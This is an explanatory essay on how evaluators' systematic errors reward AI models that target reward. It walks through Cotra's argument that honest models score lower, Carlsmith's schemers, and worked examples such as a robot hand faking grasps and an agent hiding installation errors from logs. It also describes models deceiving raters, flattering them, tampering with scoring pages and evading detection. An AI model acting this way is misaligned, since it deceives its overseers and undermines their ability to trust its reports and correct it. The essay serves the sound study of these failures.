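# How evaluators' systematic errors give an advantage to AI models that target reward

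## How an evaluator's mistakes become reward

Developers train AI language models partly by having an evaluator score their outputs. The evaluator can be a person, a second model or an automatic test, and training then makes high-scoring kinds of output more common. Some of an evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern. For example, hurried raters skim long answers, and a test suite tries a program on only a few inputs. A model that could predict these mistakes could produce what the evaluator will wrongly reward, and so outscore a model that did its task and told the truth about it. People who work on AI safety worry that this difference in scores would push training towards models that work for the score instead of the task.

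### From output to score

Researchers call the model being trained a policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces an output, the evaluator gives it a numerical reward, and an algorithm makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. One widely used algorithm has the policy write several answers to the same task and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. Whether an answer is true affects training only through the reward the evaluator gives it. If the evaluator gives three true answers 0 and one false answer 1, training makes the policy more likely to produce the false one.

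The rewards come from two main sources. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) separates training on human preferences, which mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to write down, from training on "verifiable" rewards, where a program compares a final answer with a key or runs tests on code. Training on verifiable rewards is newer but has not replaced training on preferences. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company still uses crowd workers to help improve its models through "preference selection".

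Training on human feedback usually starts with a model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of its outputs and choose the one they think is better. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, which predicts human ratings. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the outputs of the model being trained, because there are too many for people to rate.

The standard recipe for the reward model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that

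P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t).

Fitting the model means choosing scores that reproduce how often raters picked each answer. Suppose that on some kind of question raters pick a pleasing false answer over a true one 70% of the time. The best-fitting scores put the false answer ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The fitting procedure cannot identify that gap as an error, because the gap matches the raters' choices.

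Reinforcement learning can then amplify the bias toward the false answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this step, in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours reward. Suppose only two answers exist and the starting policy gives the false one 30% of the time. With the reward gap of 0.85, the false answer's share rises to 50% at β = 1 and to about 84% at β = 3, well above the 70% of raters who preferred it. The paper also reports tests of real reward models on questions in which the user voices a false belief. Each test compared the average score of 64 answers that agreed with the user with that of 64 answers that corrected the mistake. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On the majority,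 correction scored higher, and stronger selection by reward made answers more truthful.

### Errors a policy can predict

How much damage a mistake does depends heavily on whether the policy can predict it from something visible to it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random noise as error that is independent of the question and the output, given the true verdict. Systematic errors depend on the question and the output, for instance on whether an answer contains a certain word, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid them, which it can't do with random errors.

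The same distinction determines which rater errors persist in a reward model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that rater errors which are independent and centred on a stable preference behave like label noise, so averaging over many labels weakens them. Averaging does not remove a persistent bias in the same direction, even if each rater works alone. They suggest that the strain of annotation work may create such a bias. They have not yet tested this hypothesis, but the statistical point holds for any shared bias.

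*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested how noise affects reward models by randomly swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a standard set of human comparisons. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced the reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer by only 0.9 percentage points. The margin between good and bad answers was more sensitive to noise, and halved when between a sixth and a third of the labels were swapped, depending on the model. As the noise grew, the reward models' scores depended more on answer length. The scores still tended to follow length when half the labels were swapped, even though labels that noisy carry no information about which answer people preferred. Random error among raters can therefore become a systematic preference in a reward model.

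*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of evaluator error in training with automatic checkers and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one of those studies, a model's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from about 5% to 72% even though the experimenters had flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. With clean rewards it reached 76%. Noise mostly slows learning, although a different model collapsed at 30% noise.

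Egashira and colleagues planted systematic errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began opening its answers with it, and its accuracy stalled at 64%, by Gupta and Joshi's figures, compared with 86% with a correct checker. When the accepted word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code with an invented result underneath, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Similar errors also occur without being planted. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which the evaluator was a language model that wrongly rewarded phrases that sound like the start of reasoning. After training, 94% of the outputs from the model being trained consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

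Some systematic errors do little harm to an honest model. If a checker predictably rejects "0.5" because its answer key has "1/2", a policy can adapt honestly by writing the fraction. In the arithmetic experiments, wrongful rejections of one answer format delayed learning but had little other effect. Errors are dangerous when a policy can exploit them only by asserting something false or leaving work undone. Whether an error is predictable also depends on the information available to the policy. A typing error in an answer key may persist for years, but if nothing in the question hints at it, the error is random to a policy given that question for the first time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines persistent errors of this kind, which vary from task to task. They occur in real test suites, but studies of random flips leave them out.

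Human raters make many kinds of mistakes that could become reward. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) separated the problems that better practice could fix, such as carelessness and lack of time, from those that no form of human feedback would remove. The second group includes tasks too hard for people to judge and the fact that people can be misled, so a model that sounds confident while wrong may earn better ratings. They also reported that raters agree with one another, or with the researchers, only 63–77% of the time. This disagreement might be noise, or it might come from groups of raters with different but stable views, which a policy could exploit if it could tell which group it faced. High agreement would not rule out systematic errors either, because raters can share a misconception. Recchia,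 Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, raise the related concern that evaluators' biases can also lead to systematic errors in methods for helping people check models more capable than themselves.

### Two policies and the difference between their scores

An honest policy does the task as its developers intend and truthfully reports what it did and what it believes. A reward-targeting policy predicts what the evaluator will reward and produces that. The two policies behave differently only in cases the evaluator misjudges.

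"Reward-targeting" describes a model's behaviour, whatever its motive. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a training-gamer if it understands how it is being trained and deliberately aims at reward. He compares such models to engineers at a widget company who work for their performance reviews. One engineer simply likes good reviews, much as a model might value reward for its own sake. Another wants a raise to buy a nicer house. Carlsmith reserves "schemer" for a model that seeks reward in training so that it, or other AIs, will have power later. A schemer and a model that values reward for its own sake both target reward, and their scores during training may not distinguish them.

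Carlsmith contrasts models that target reward with "training saints", which pursue the thing being rewarded and take no interest in the reward process. A training saint resembles the honest policy, but the two can behave differently when the evaluator is faulty, because the thing being rewarded is then not quite what the developers wanted.

A model might also make no predictions about its evaluator at all. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes models that pursue reward or something close to it from models with rote habits, such as writing the expected answer directly into a program when a test is faulty. The model that opened every answer with "Certainly" had a habit of this kind, which required no information about who was scoring it or why.

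The reward advantage is the difference between two averages taken over the same training tasks:

reward advantage = average reward of the reward-targeting policy − average reward of the honest policy.

The comparison is only fair if the two policies are equally capable; otherwise the difference partly measures skill.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tasks, an evaluator gives 1 point for each answer it accepts and 0 for each it rejects, but it reverses 10% of its verdicts at random. Two policies both know every true answer. The honest policy gives those answers and collects about 900 points, or 0.90 per task. The reward-targeting policy cannot do better, because it can't tell which verdicts will be reversed and a false answer would pass only 10% of the time. It therefore gives the true answers and also averages 0.90, so the random errors give it no reward advantage.

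If the evaluator makes no random errors but accepts a false answer and rejects the true one on 30 recognisable tasks, the honest policy loses those 30 points and averages 0.97. These tasks might be questions about a popular misconception that the raters share. A policy that gives the false answers the raters accept averages 1.00, so its reward advantage is 0.03. This evaluator creates an advantage even though it is right 97% of the time, whereas the earlier evaluator created none despite being right only 90% of the time. Random error reduces the advantage from exploiting systematic error but doesn't reverse it. When both kinds of error occur together, the honest policy averages 0.876 and the other policy averages 0.900, a difference of 0.024.

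The advantage of 0.03 is a maximum. A policy that spots 20 of the 30 tasks but also gives false answers on 5 others, where the raters know better, gains 20 points and loses 5, for an advantage of 0.015. If more of its false answers lose points than gain them, it scores lower than an honest policy. The incentive is also concentrated in the 30 tasks, which the average doesn't show. On each of them, the false answer earns a full point more than the true one, and an algorithm that compares answers to the same task will push the policy towards the false answer at full strength.

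The evaluator's errors also change as the policy learns. Gupta and Joshi describe an evaluator that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives a reason to expect something similar with human reviewers: optimisation removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look.

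How much a real evaluator error favours a model that targets reward depends on how much lower the honest answer scored, if at all, and on whether a fixed habit could have earned the difference. An evaluator can be badly wrong without favouring dishonesty, and a real advantage may be tiny or confined to a few tasks. Carlsmith borrows an example from the journalist Kelsey Piper, in which someone asks a model whether it wants to help humans. A cheerful yes would probably please raters more than a long, uncertain answer about what an AI's wants amount to, even if the uncertain answer were truer. The honest answer would earn less reward, but a model could learn the cheerful yes as a stock reply. Modelling the evaluator earns extra reward only when the highest-scoring answer varies with who is judging or what they can check, as it would if one rater held a misconception and the next did not.

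Whether evaluator error raises or lowers the scores of models that target reward matters to the dispute over scheming. Carlsmith put the chance that ordinary training of an advanced, goal-directed model would produce a schemer at about 25%. Much of his case for worry is a counting argument that many different long-term goals would give a model reason to seek reward in training, while the goals of a well-behaved model that scores equally well are far more specific. His main ground for comfort is that training does not pick goals at random, and steady pressure against schemers could outweigh their greater number. One source of such pressure is the effort schemers must spend working out that reward serves their plans. Evaluator error would add to this pressure if it made reward-targeting policies score lower, and would offset some or all of it if it made them score higher. Higher scores would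 also favour models that want reward for its own sake, and *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains that several motives can produce equally well-rewarded behaviour. This leaves open whether training turns a reward advantage into a motive. But if Ajeya Cotra's argument that honest models score lower is right, it weakens one of the better reasons for thinking that training will select against schemers on its own.

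## Ajeya Cotra's argument that honest models score lower

Cotra published the argument in July 2022 in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, a long essay about how an AI company could lose control of a model it had trained. She worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds AI safety research. The argument is part of her larger case that an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, if training on human feedback and other measures of performance is enough to build them, and if companies take only basic and obvious safety measures. She assumed the racing and the minimal safety effort to see what would happen without special precautions, and was not forecasting them. Her claim about honesty therefore applies to training with ordinary precautions. In a later comment she wrote that more careful methods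 would reduce honest models' disadvantage in reward, though probably not eliminate it.

### A model that understands its evaluators

Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to do scientific research at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text, video and other data, and to imitate people using computers. Magma then applies reinforcement learning to a wide mix of tasks, including mathematics puzzles, games, programming, business advice and questions from people. On the questions, evaluators reward answers they believe are truthful or helpful and penalise those they believe are false or overconfident. The argument starts from the fact that these beliefs can be wrong.

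Alex has to know about that gap to use it deliberately. Cotra expected a model capable of frontier research to understand its own training very well, because it would have so much evidence about it. Much of Alex's reward comes from people, so it can learn from their ratings what they look for and what they fail to understand. Magma also wants Alex to do machine learning research, which includes writing reward signals for other models and building the web pages where evaluators enter their scores. Cotra compared Alex to an English major who knows how a professor's politics affect the grading of essays. She was describing a future model. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, could say that it was a language model, but she judged its knowledge of its own situation superficial and inconsistent.

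Suppose Alex knows that its evaluators are wrong about something, so that the truth would earn less reward than the answer they believe. A reward-targeting policy would give the answer they believe, knowingly disregarding what they intended. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". Here she claims only that this policy would earn more reward than the alternatives. She addresses separately whether training would find it.

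In Cotra's main illustration, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, or that species arose by natural selection, the evaluators would mark an honest report as false and perhaps as dangerous. Alex would get more reward by hiding or softening the discovery. This could happen even if the evaluators were the most learned people of their age and sincerely wanted to reward the truth. Cotra thought it would be very surprising if the engineers who choose feedback at a modern company made no comparable errors.

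The example only works if Alex knows that the Church is wrong. If Alex had come to believe from its training texts that the Earth is stationary, it would sincerely give the answer its evaluators wanted, and honesty would not lower its score. Where the Church has a settled doctrine, Alex could also get full marks by repeating it out of habit. It would need to predict its evaluators' judgments only on new questions, such as how scholars trained in scripture would react to a discovery Alex had made.

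### Where the extra reward comes from

False beliefs are only one of the three sources of extra reward that Cotra names. Alex could also make itself seem more hardworking, kind or ethical than it is, or appear to share an evaluator's politics. She compares this to a barista who earns bigger tips by being more charming. In this case the evaluator misjudges Alex or the quality of its work, but may have no false beliefs about the world.

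The remaining source is harm that people predictably underestimate. Cotra's examples from human affairs include diet pills, the risks that investors ignored before the 2008 financial crisis, and air pollution, which harms many people a little. She suggests that Alex might make Magma's supply chain more efficient from day to day but more exposed to rare, very costly shortages. Evaluators would see the efficiency gain when they assigned the reward, but the shortage might come years later. An honest policy could still recommend the change, but it would have to mention the serious risk, which would often lower its score. If Alex did not know about the risk, the recommendation would be an ordinary mistake and would not support Cotra's argument.

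An appendix to the essay adds more blatant possibilities, such as Alex editing the record of its actions before evaluators see it, altering the scoring page so that a "thumbs down" counts as a "thumbs up", or bribing an employee. Cotra considered these more speculative because opportunities might be rare and people who discovered the tampering would probably punish it heavily. She thought evaluators might not notice anything wrong with softer kinds of manipulation even when they examined them directly.

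Cotra worried about how a policy that had learned to work for reward would behave once it could seize control of the reward. She did not think white lies and flattery during training were very dangerous in themselves, since students, employees and advertisers behave this way all the time.

### Why honesty could at best tie

Cotra's strongest claim about reward is that an honest policy cannot earn more than one that plays the training game. The two can earn the same only if training contains no situation in which Alex could realise that dishonesty or manipulation would increase its reward. If even a few such situations remain, the policy that earns the most reward is to play the training game and watch for them. If Magma eliminated all of them, reward would favour neither policy. Cotra thought it unclear which would then develop, though she leaned towards the training game.

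The reasoning behind this is short. On every task, the honest answer is one of the answers open to a reward-targeting policy. If that policy can predict rewards, it gives the honest answer whenever honesty pays best and switches only when something else pays more. Let R(x, y) be the reward for answer y on task x, and let h(x) be the honest answer. Then

max over y of R(x, y) ≥ R(x, h(x))

on every task, and so on average too. The two averages are equal only if the honest answer is among the best-paid answers on every task.

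The claim therefore holds for any evaluator, however careful, because a better evaluator changes which answers score highest but doesn't change the inequality. It is also fairly weak, because it doesn't specify the size of the difference, and one exploitable task in a million would satisfy it. Cotra believed that the honest policy would earn significantly less, and she needed this stronger claim. She allowed that if honesty earned almost as much, some natural simplicity in telling the truth might be enough to favor the honest policy.

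### Remedies and Cotra's answers

Magma could have Alex's answers rated by people who know more than those asking the questions. In Cotra's example, Alex answers people who believe the Earth is flat, but its reward comes from people who know it is round. Designers could repeat the step, with sixth-graders judging how honestly Alex treats third-graders, and ninth-graders judging how it treats sixth-graders. The hope is that Alex would learn to expect a wiser judge and always tell the truth. Cotra agreed that this would stop some kinds of deception. But the chain has to end with the best evaluators Magma can find, and Alex could act as if they were always the judges. The Church could have appointed its most brilliant scholars as judges and still have rewarded the wrong astronomy. Asking Alex to answer as a very wise person would has a similar weakness, since Alex could say whatever ordinary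 people imagine a wise person would say.

In an earlier exchange on the forum LessWrong, now in *All of Ajeya Cotra's Comments + Replies*, an honest model and a model that predicts its evaluator earn exactly the same score. A commenter called redbird proposed training a model to answer a yes-or-no question about a video. The model would see a weak evaluator's answer, which the designers had deliberately made wrong in 10% of cases. A much stronger evaluator, assumed to be always right, would determine the reward: 1 point for confirming a correct answer, 10 for correcting a wrong one, and minus 1,000 for any error. A model that copied the weak evaluator would average −99.1 points, while an honest model that knew the truth and a model that predicted the strong evaluator would both average 1.9. The penalty therefore discourages copying the weak evaluator but doesn't favor honesty over predicting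 the strong one. Redbird asked how a model could learn to predict an evaluator whose answers it never saw. Cotra replied that in a worst-case analysis she could assume the trained model happened to have that ability.

Another remedy would be to require Alex to justify its answers. Cotra expected this to work well in mathematics and parts of physics, where people can check a proof or watch a demonstration. In policy, economics and much of biology, the evidence is more open to interpretation, and the most persuasive argument is not reliably the most correct. Evaluators can also be wrong about what counts as a good argument. The Church, for example, would have wanted Alex to justify its astronomy from the Bible or papal declarations. Debate is one attempt to solve these problems by breaking a hard claim into smaller ones until people can judge each with confidence. In 2022 Cotra knew of no working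 version, and the only systematic study she knew of, which used human debaters, had concluded that dishonest debaters often had a winning strategy. She added that acquiring knowledge might be much cheaper than explaining it, which would tempt companies to skip the explanations.

Varied raters might help because their biases differ. If Alex talks to a Democrat and a Republican scores the conversation, for instance, pandering becomes risky. This hope comes partly from an experiment in which researchers trained a model to collect a gem in a maze. The gem was always yellow, and the model learned to go after yellow things. Had the gems been many colours, it would have been more likely to learn to seek gems. Cotra accepted that uncertainty about who was scoring might often make Alex less manipulative, but she answered that Alex could pick up clues about the likely rater and that some tactics, such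 as flattery, work on nearly everyone. Facing many unusual situations might also train Alex to work out how to maximise reward each time, because no simple rule would cover them all. Her point about flattery is the strongest objection, since varying the raters doesn't correct a bias they share.

Finally, Magma could set traps, such as letting Alex believe it could hack the scoring website, then penalising it heavily for trying and rewarding it for refraining or asking a person. Cotra thought this would probably reduce fraud, theft and hacking, even in some cases where Alex could have got away with them. But she argued that Alex would eventually learn things it could be confident no person knew. If it found a software flaw that only its own discoveries about computer hardware revealed, the flaw could hardly be a trap, because Magma's engineers would not have known how to set one. Retroactively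 lowering the reward for misconduct discovered later has a similar limit, because it discourages only what people might eventually discover. Cotra's argument is convincing for a model that knows far more than its trainers, but if the model is at roughly their level, well-designed traps might cover most of the opportunities for misconduct it could recognise.

Cotra listed more ambitious measures that might work, such as training evaluators to resist manipulation, rewarding honest procedures instead of good results, and inspecting a model's internal workings for its motives. More recently, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction, which scores models by how well they predict one another's answers, so no person has to know which answer is right. The idea is that a well-informed model can imitate a poorly informed one but not the reverse. The proof that the method works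 rests on strong assumptions.

### Adding the costs of dishonesty

Cotra's answers give good reason to think that some exploitable tasks would survive the remedies. Exploiting them might still not pay, because a policy that looks for such tasks has costs an honest policy avoids. A simple formula combines the gains and the costs:

reward advantage = f(a·g − d·P) − k

Here f is the share of training tasks on which an evaluator's error gives a dishonest answer a higher score than an honest one, and a is the chance that the policy predicts the error correctly. A correct prediction lets it score g points more than the honest answer would. Someone catches the attempt with probability d, and the policy then loses P points. The policy also loses k on every task because of the extra reasoning, including tasks where it finds nothing to exploit.

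Take the earlier example of 1,000 tasks with 30 exploitable ones, so that f = 0.03. Suppose the policy predicts the error 80% of the time, gains 1 point when it does, and loses 5 points on the 5% of attempts that someone catches. With a reasoning cost of 0.002 points per task, the advantage is

0.03 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.05 × 5) − 0.002 = +0.0145.

If people catch 20% of attempts instead, it becomes

0.03 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5) − 0.002 = −0.008,

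and the honest policy scores higher. The sign changes when evaluators catch about one attempt in seven. These values are only illustrative, but they show that evaluators don't have to catch most lies for honesty to come out ahead, provided the penalty is several times the gain.

At the lower rate of detection, dishonesty no longer raises the total score when fewer than about 4 tasks in 1,000 are exploitable, because the policy loses points for its reasoning on all 1,000. The formula also leaves out false answers on the 970 ordinary tasks, where the evaluators can recognize them as false. Fifteen such answers would lose the policy 15 points, slightly more than the 14.5 it gains overall.

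In real training, the extra reasoning could lower a model's score if the model's time is limited or if speed is rewarded, as it is in some of the mathematics tasks Cotra gives Alex. One commenter on her essay similarly argued that a Go program would play better if it considered only how to win within the rules, because any time it spent on how to hack its computer would be wasted. The commenter later withdrew the objection, but it is right about a Go program with no realistic way to hack anything, since f is then zero and the extra reasoning only lowers the score. The objection is much weaker for a model that answers people's questions, because such a model has to understand its readers anyway and may need little extra reasoning to predict their reactions.

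The chance of detection varies widely among Cotra's sources of reward. When evaluators share a false belief, they will almost never catch a lie that agrees with it, and they may even penalise the truth. Tampering with the scoring page carries a real chance of discovery and a heavy penalty. Concealed harms fall between these two, because the harm may surface later, and people can then revise the reward. The Church example is therefore the strongest form of the argument, and the more dramatic examples of hacking are weaker.

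The claim that honesty can at best tie assumes a policy that predicts rewards perfectly without using any resources to do so, so a negative advantage doesn't contradict it. Such a policy only needs to know the correct odds, not every outcome. When people catch 20% of attempts, the average attempt gains 0.8 points and loses 1, for a net loss of 0.2. A policy that knew this would stop lying and match the honest policy, except for the resources it had used on reasoning.

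The model could score even higher if it could tell which tasks would expose its dishonesty. Suppose dishonesty is always detected in 6 of the 30 exploitable tasks, where it loses the model 5 points, and never detected in the other 24. The average detection rate is still 20%. The table compares four policies with an honest one over the 1,000 tasks.

| Policy | Points gained | Penalties | Reasoning cost | Advantage per task |
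|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies on all 30 tasks, with 80% accuracy | 24 | 30 | 2 | −0.008 |
| Cannot recognise traps but knows the odds, so stays honest | 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.002 |
| Recognises and avoids the traps, with 80% accuracy elsewhere | 19.2 | 0 | 2 | +0.0172 |
| Predicts perfectly and at no cost | 24 | 0 | 0 | +0.024 |

The honest policy scores higher than the first two. It beats the policy that knows the odds only by the amount that reasoning lowers that policy's score. The margin is larger only when the competing policy misjudges the situation. Training would also tend to correct the misjudgement, since each penalty makes similar behaviour less likely. That could produce an honest model, or one that lies only when it is safe. Cotra's claim is therefore best read as describing a limit that reward-targeting policies approach as they get better at predicting their evaluators. A model with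 a mediocre understanding of its evaluators could score below an honest one for a long time during training.

### Replies that dispute the reward claim

Many people who replied to Cotra accept that dishonest models can get more reward, but question how the extra reward would affect what a model learns in training. Some hold that honesty is simpler or that models learn it early, while *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that trained models will not primarily value reward. Fewer question whether the extra reward is common or large.

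The most direct challenge came from a commenter called Not Relevant. They argued that once a model could reliably do what people want, the pressure to care about reward itself would be very weak, since reward and people's wishes would differ only through operator error, cosmic rays and other very rare events. In the formula, f would be close to zero. Cotra disagreed because she thought that in basically every complex task a model could do slightly better by thinking about the reward and being a little less than fully forthright, for instance by covering up small flaws in its work. Not Relevant found this "pretty convincing".

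Cotra's reply changes the argument from large gains on a few tasks to tiny gains on nearly all tasks. If every task offers an extra hundredth of a point, the other values stay as they were, and there is no risk of detection, the advantage is 0.01 × 0.8 − 0.002, or +0.006. Even a slight risk would reverse that. If evaluators caught one attempt in a hundred and deducted 1 point, the expected loss would exceed the whole gain. The reply therefore depends on evaluators letting small manipulations go almost unpunished. That is plausible, given how hard it is to say where presentation ends and manipulation begins, but Cotra offered no measurements. Not Relevant had also asked for a fuller catalogue of the flaws in human feedback to get a sense of how common they are, which would have been the right evidence.

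Another commenter argued that the gap between honesty's score and the best possible score depends on how people assign rewards, and that a clever scheme might nearly close it. For example, developers could train only on questions whose answers the evaluators are extremely confident about. The commenter acknowledged that the model would then get no training on anything people are unsure of, and doubted for other reasons that rewarding apparent honesty would produce real honesty. Evaluators can also be confident and wrong, as the Church was about astronomy. Cotra agreed that the problem did not seem obviously impossible to solve. She suggested combining easy questions with debate, AI assistance for evaluators, and checks on whether different versions of a model give consistent answers. She said her claim of a big gap applied to training without such efforts.

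Evidence since 2022 supports parts of the argument. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* cites studies from 2024 in which models exploited human oversight in realistic settings. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculates that current models try to appear to have performed well across many kinds of task, sometimes at the expense of other objectives. It calls this similar to reward-seeking, but combined with more specific bad habits. Neither source shows how much lower an honest model would have scored on the same tasks.

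The mention of habits bears on a question Not Relevant still had after conceding the main point. A model might learn each flaw in its feedback directly, as a habit such as hiding small mistakes or sounding confident, or it might work out each time what would be rewarded. Not Relevant was sure that some flaws would eventually be easier to exploit by reasoning about reward, but did not know whether that reasoning would come to determine the model's aims or remain one tendency among many.

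## A simulated robot hand and evaluators who see only part of what happens

Evaluators can make predictable mistakes because they can't see something important. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, with a reward based on people's judgments of short video clips. As OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes, the hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

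### How the hand misled its raters

The method was an early version of training on human comparisons, in which people compared pairs of video clips instead of written answers. The agent began by moving at random. As it trained, people kept comparing new pairs of clips, which the system selected because its predictions of the better clip were least certain for those pairs. In another task, teaching a simulated figure to do a backflip, this took about 900 human judgments and less than an hour of a person's time.

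A single flat image gives little information about depth, so raters could mistake a hand in front of an object for a hand around it. If they could not tell the two apart at all, they would choose each about half the time, and the fitted reward would be about the same for a policy that grasped the object and an equally skilled one that faked it. The agent probably learned the fake grasp because it was easier. Moving in front of a ball takes much less control than closing fingers around it, so an agent trying things at random would find the fake grasp first and would then gain little reward by learning the real one.

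OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. The fix didn't change the learning method, but it depended on someone noticing the trick.

Hovering didn't require any knowledge that someone was watching. Rogero (2026) writes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that simple algorithms found such behaviours "more or less by accident", and that training reinforced them because they scored well. The hovering was a fixed behaviour that would work as long as the camera stayed in the same place. If the camera had moved between clips, the same position would often have exposed the gap between hand and object. To keep misleading evaluators, the system would have had to work out where the camera was.

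### What the evaluator believes happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a general theory of this kind of error. In their model, the policy has full information about its situation, but the human sees only an observation, such as a log file. Several different courses of events may produce the same log. The human therefore holds a belief, meaning a probability for each course of events that could explain the log, and rates the log by its expected value under that belief:

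G_obs(s) = sum over s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′).

Here s is what actually happened, O(s) is what the human sees of it, B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability the human assigns to s′ having happened, and G is how much the human would value each course of events if they knew about it. Standard training treats the human's choices as if they were based on s itself, so with enough comparisons it learns G_obs instead of G and favours the policy whose results look best.

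Let J be a policy's average true value and J_obs its average apparent value. The human sometimes overestimates what the policy achieved and sometimes underestimates it. If E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Suppose training produces a policy that looks better than the best one but is worse. Its J_obs is higher and its J is lower, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This means the human overestimates it more than the best policy, underestimates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimates "deceptive inflation", because the policy makes its results look better than they are. They call the decrease in underestimates "overjustification" when it comes at the expense of true value, because the policy spends effort on impressing the human. They compare overjustification to a PhD student spending an entire weekly meeting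 proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

They prove that if the same events always produce the same observation, at least one of these failures must occur whenever training on a partial view selects a worse policy over the best one. The theorem doesn't imply that training will select a worse policy. The robot hand's behaviour would count as deceptive inflation, which doesn't require any intention to deceive.

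### An agent that hides its error messages

In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The human reads only the log. The agent can run the CUDA installation normally, so that the log records success or failure, or it can add a short instruction that discards error messages. It can also stop after installing the drivers.

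The drivers are worth 1 point and a working copy of CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r points because the human dislikes it. Suppose r is 1 and half of all attempts succeed. A success brings the total to 11 and appears in the log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. A failure that appears in the log brings the total to −4.

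A hidden failure has a true value of −5, but its log contains only the message that the drivers installed correctly. The log would be the same if the agent had stopped after installing them, which would be worth 1. A human who considers these two explanations equally likely would estimate the log's value as 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2.

| Policy | True value | Value as judged from the log |
|---|---|---|
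| Installs CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The honest policy logs its errors, and it loses reward only when the installation fails. On each failure it scores 2 points less than the policy that hides errors, and half the attempts fail, so the reward advantage of hiding is 1 point per task. If 90% of attempts succeeded, the advantage would be only 0.2. More generally,

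reward advantage = (1 − p) · [5 − h(5 + r)],

where p is the chance of success and h is the probability the human gives to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. Hiding pays whenever h is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1 the threshold is 83%, so a human who thought concealment four times as likely as the innocent explanation would still reward it. With r = 5, the threshold drops to 50%.

Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training a small simulated agent on the choices of a simulated human. The agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicted. This confirms the mathematics but isn't evidence about how real people read logs.

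Hiding errors can also be a fixed habit, since the agent only has to add the same instruction to every installation command. If readers differed, the agent could earn more by predicting who would evaluate it. Suppose half of the readers think a hidden failure is 50% likely and the other half think it is 95% likely. Always hiding errors gains 1 point with the trusting readers and loses 0.35 with the suspicious ones, for an average advantage of 0.325. An agent that could tell who would read the log would hide errors only from the trusting readers, for an average advantage of 0.5. On these numbers, an agent that always hides errors gets about two-thirds of the available advantage, and it would have to model the evaluator to get the rest.

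More suspicion is not always better. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the best choice is to stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1 point, whereas attempting CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5 on average. But a human who thinks there is a 90% chance that a drivers-only log hides a failure will value that log at −4.4. Training then favours the attempt, because the full log shows that the agent isn't hiding anything. This is called overjustification. The agent doesn't lie, but it scores 1.9 points higher than a policy that does what the human wants. In this example, if the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, stopping is never the highest-scoring choice, however suspicious the human is.

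An evaluator's trust can be just as unhelpful. In another example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so a log with no errors could mean that NumPy installed correctly or that the agent never tried to install it. The agent can also produce a detailed log, which the human values at −1 because it is a nuisance. Suppose half of all installation attempts succeed. If the human believes that a log with no errors means success more than 30% of the time, the agent scores highest by skipping NumPy and getting credit for installing it. If the human's estimate is below 30%, the agent scores highest by producing the detailed log. Installing NumPy with the default log, which is what the human wants, never scores highest.

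### When the failure disappears

The problem disappears if the human sees everything relevant, or sees only part but still ranks the best policy first. In the CUDA example with a 50% success rate, suspicion above 83% is enough to produce that ranking. The problem also disappears if the human knows exactly which policy the agent follows and reasons perfectly about its consequences. Someone who knew that the agent always hid errors would treat a log without CUDA as proof of failure. The hiding policy's apparent value would then fall to its true value of 3.0, below the 3.5 for honest logging. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The policy also keeps changing during training, so the human would have to keep learning what the current policy is.

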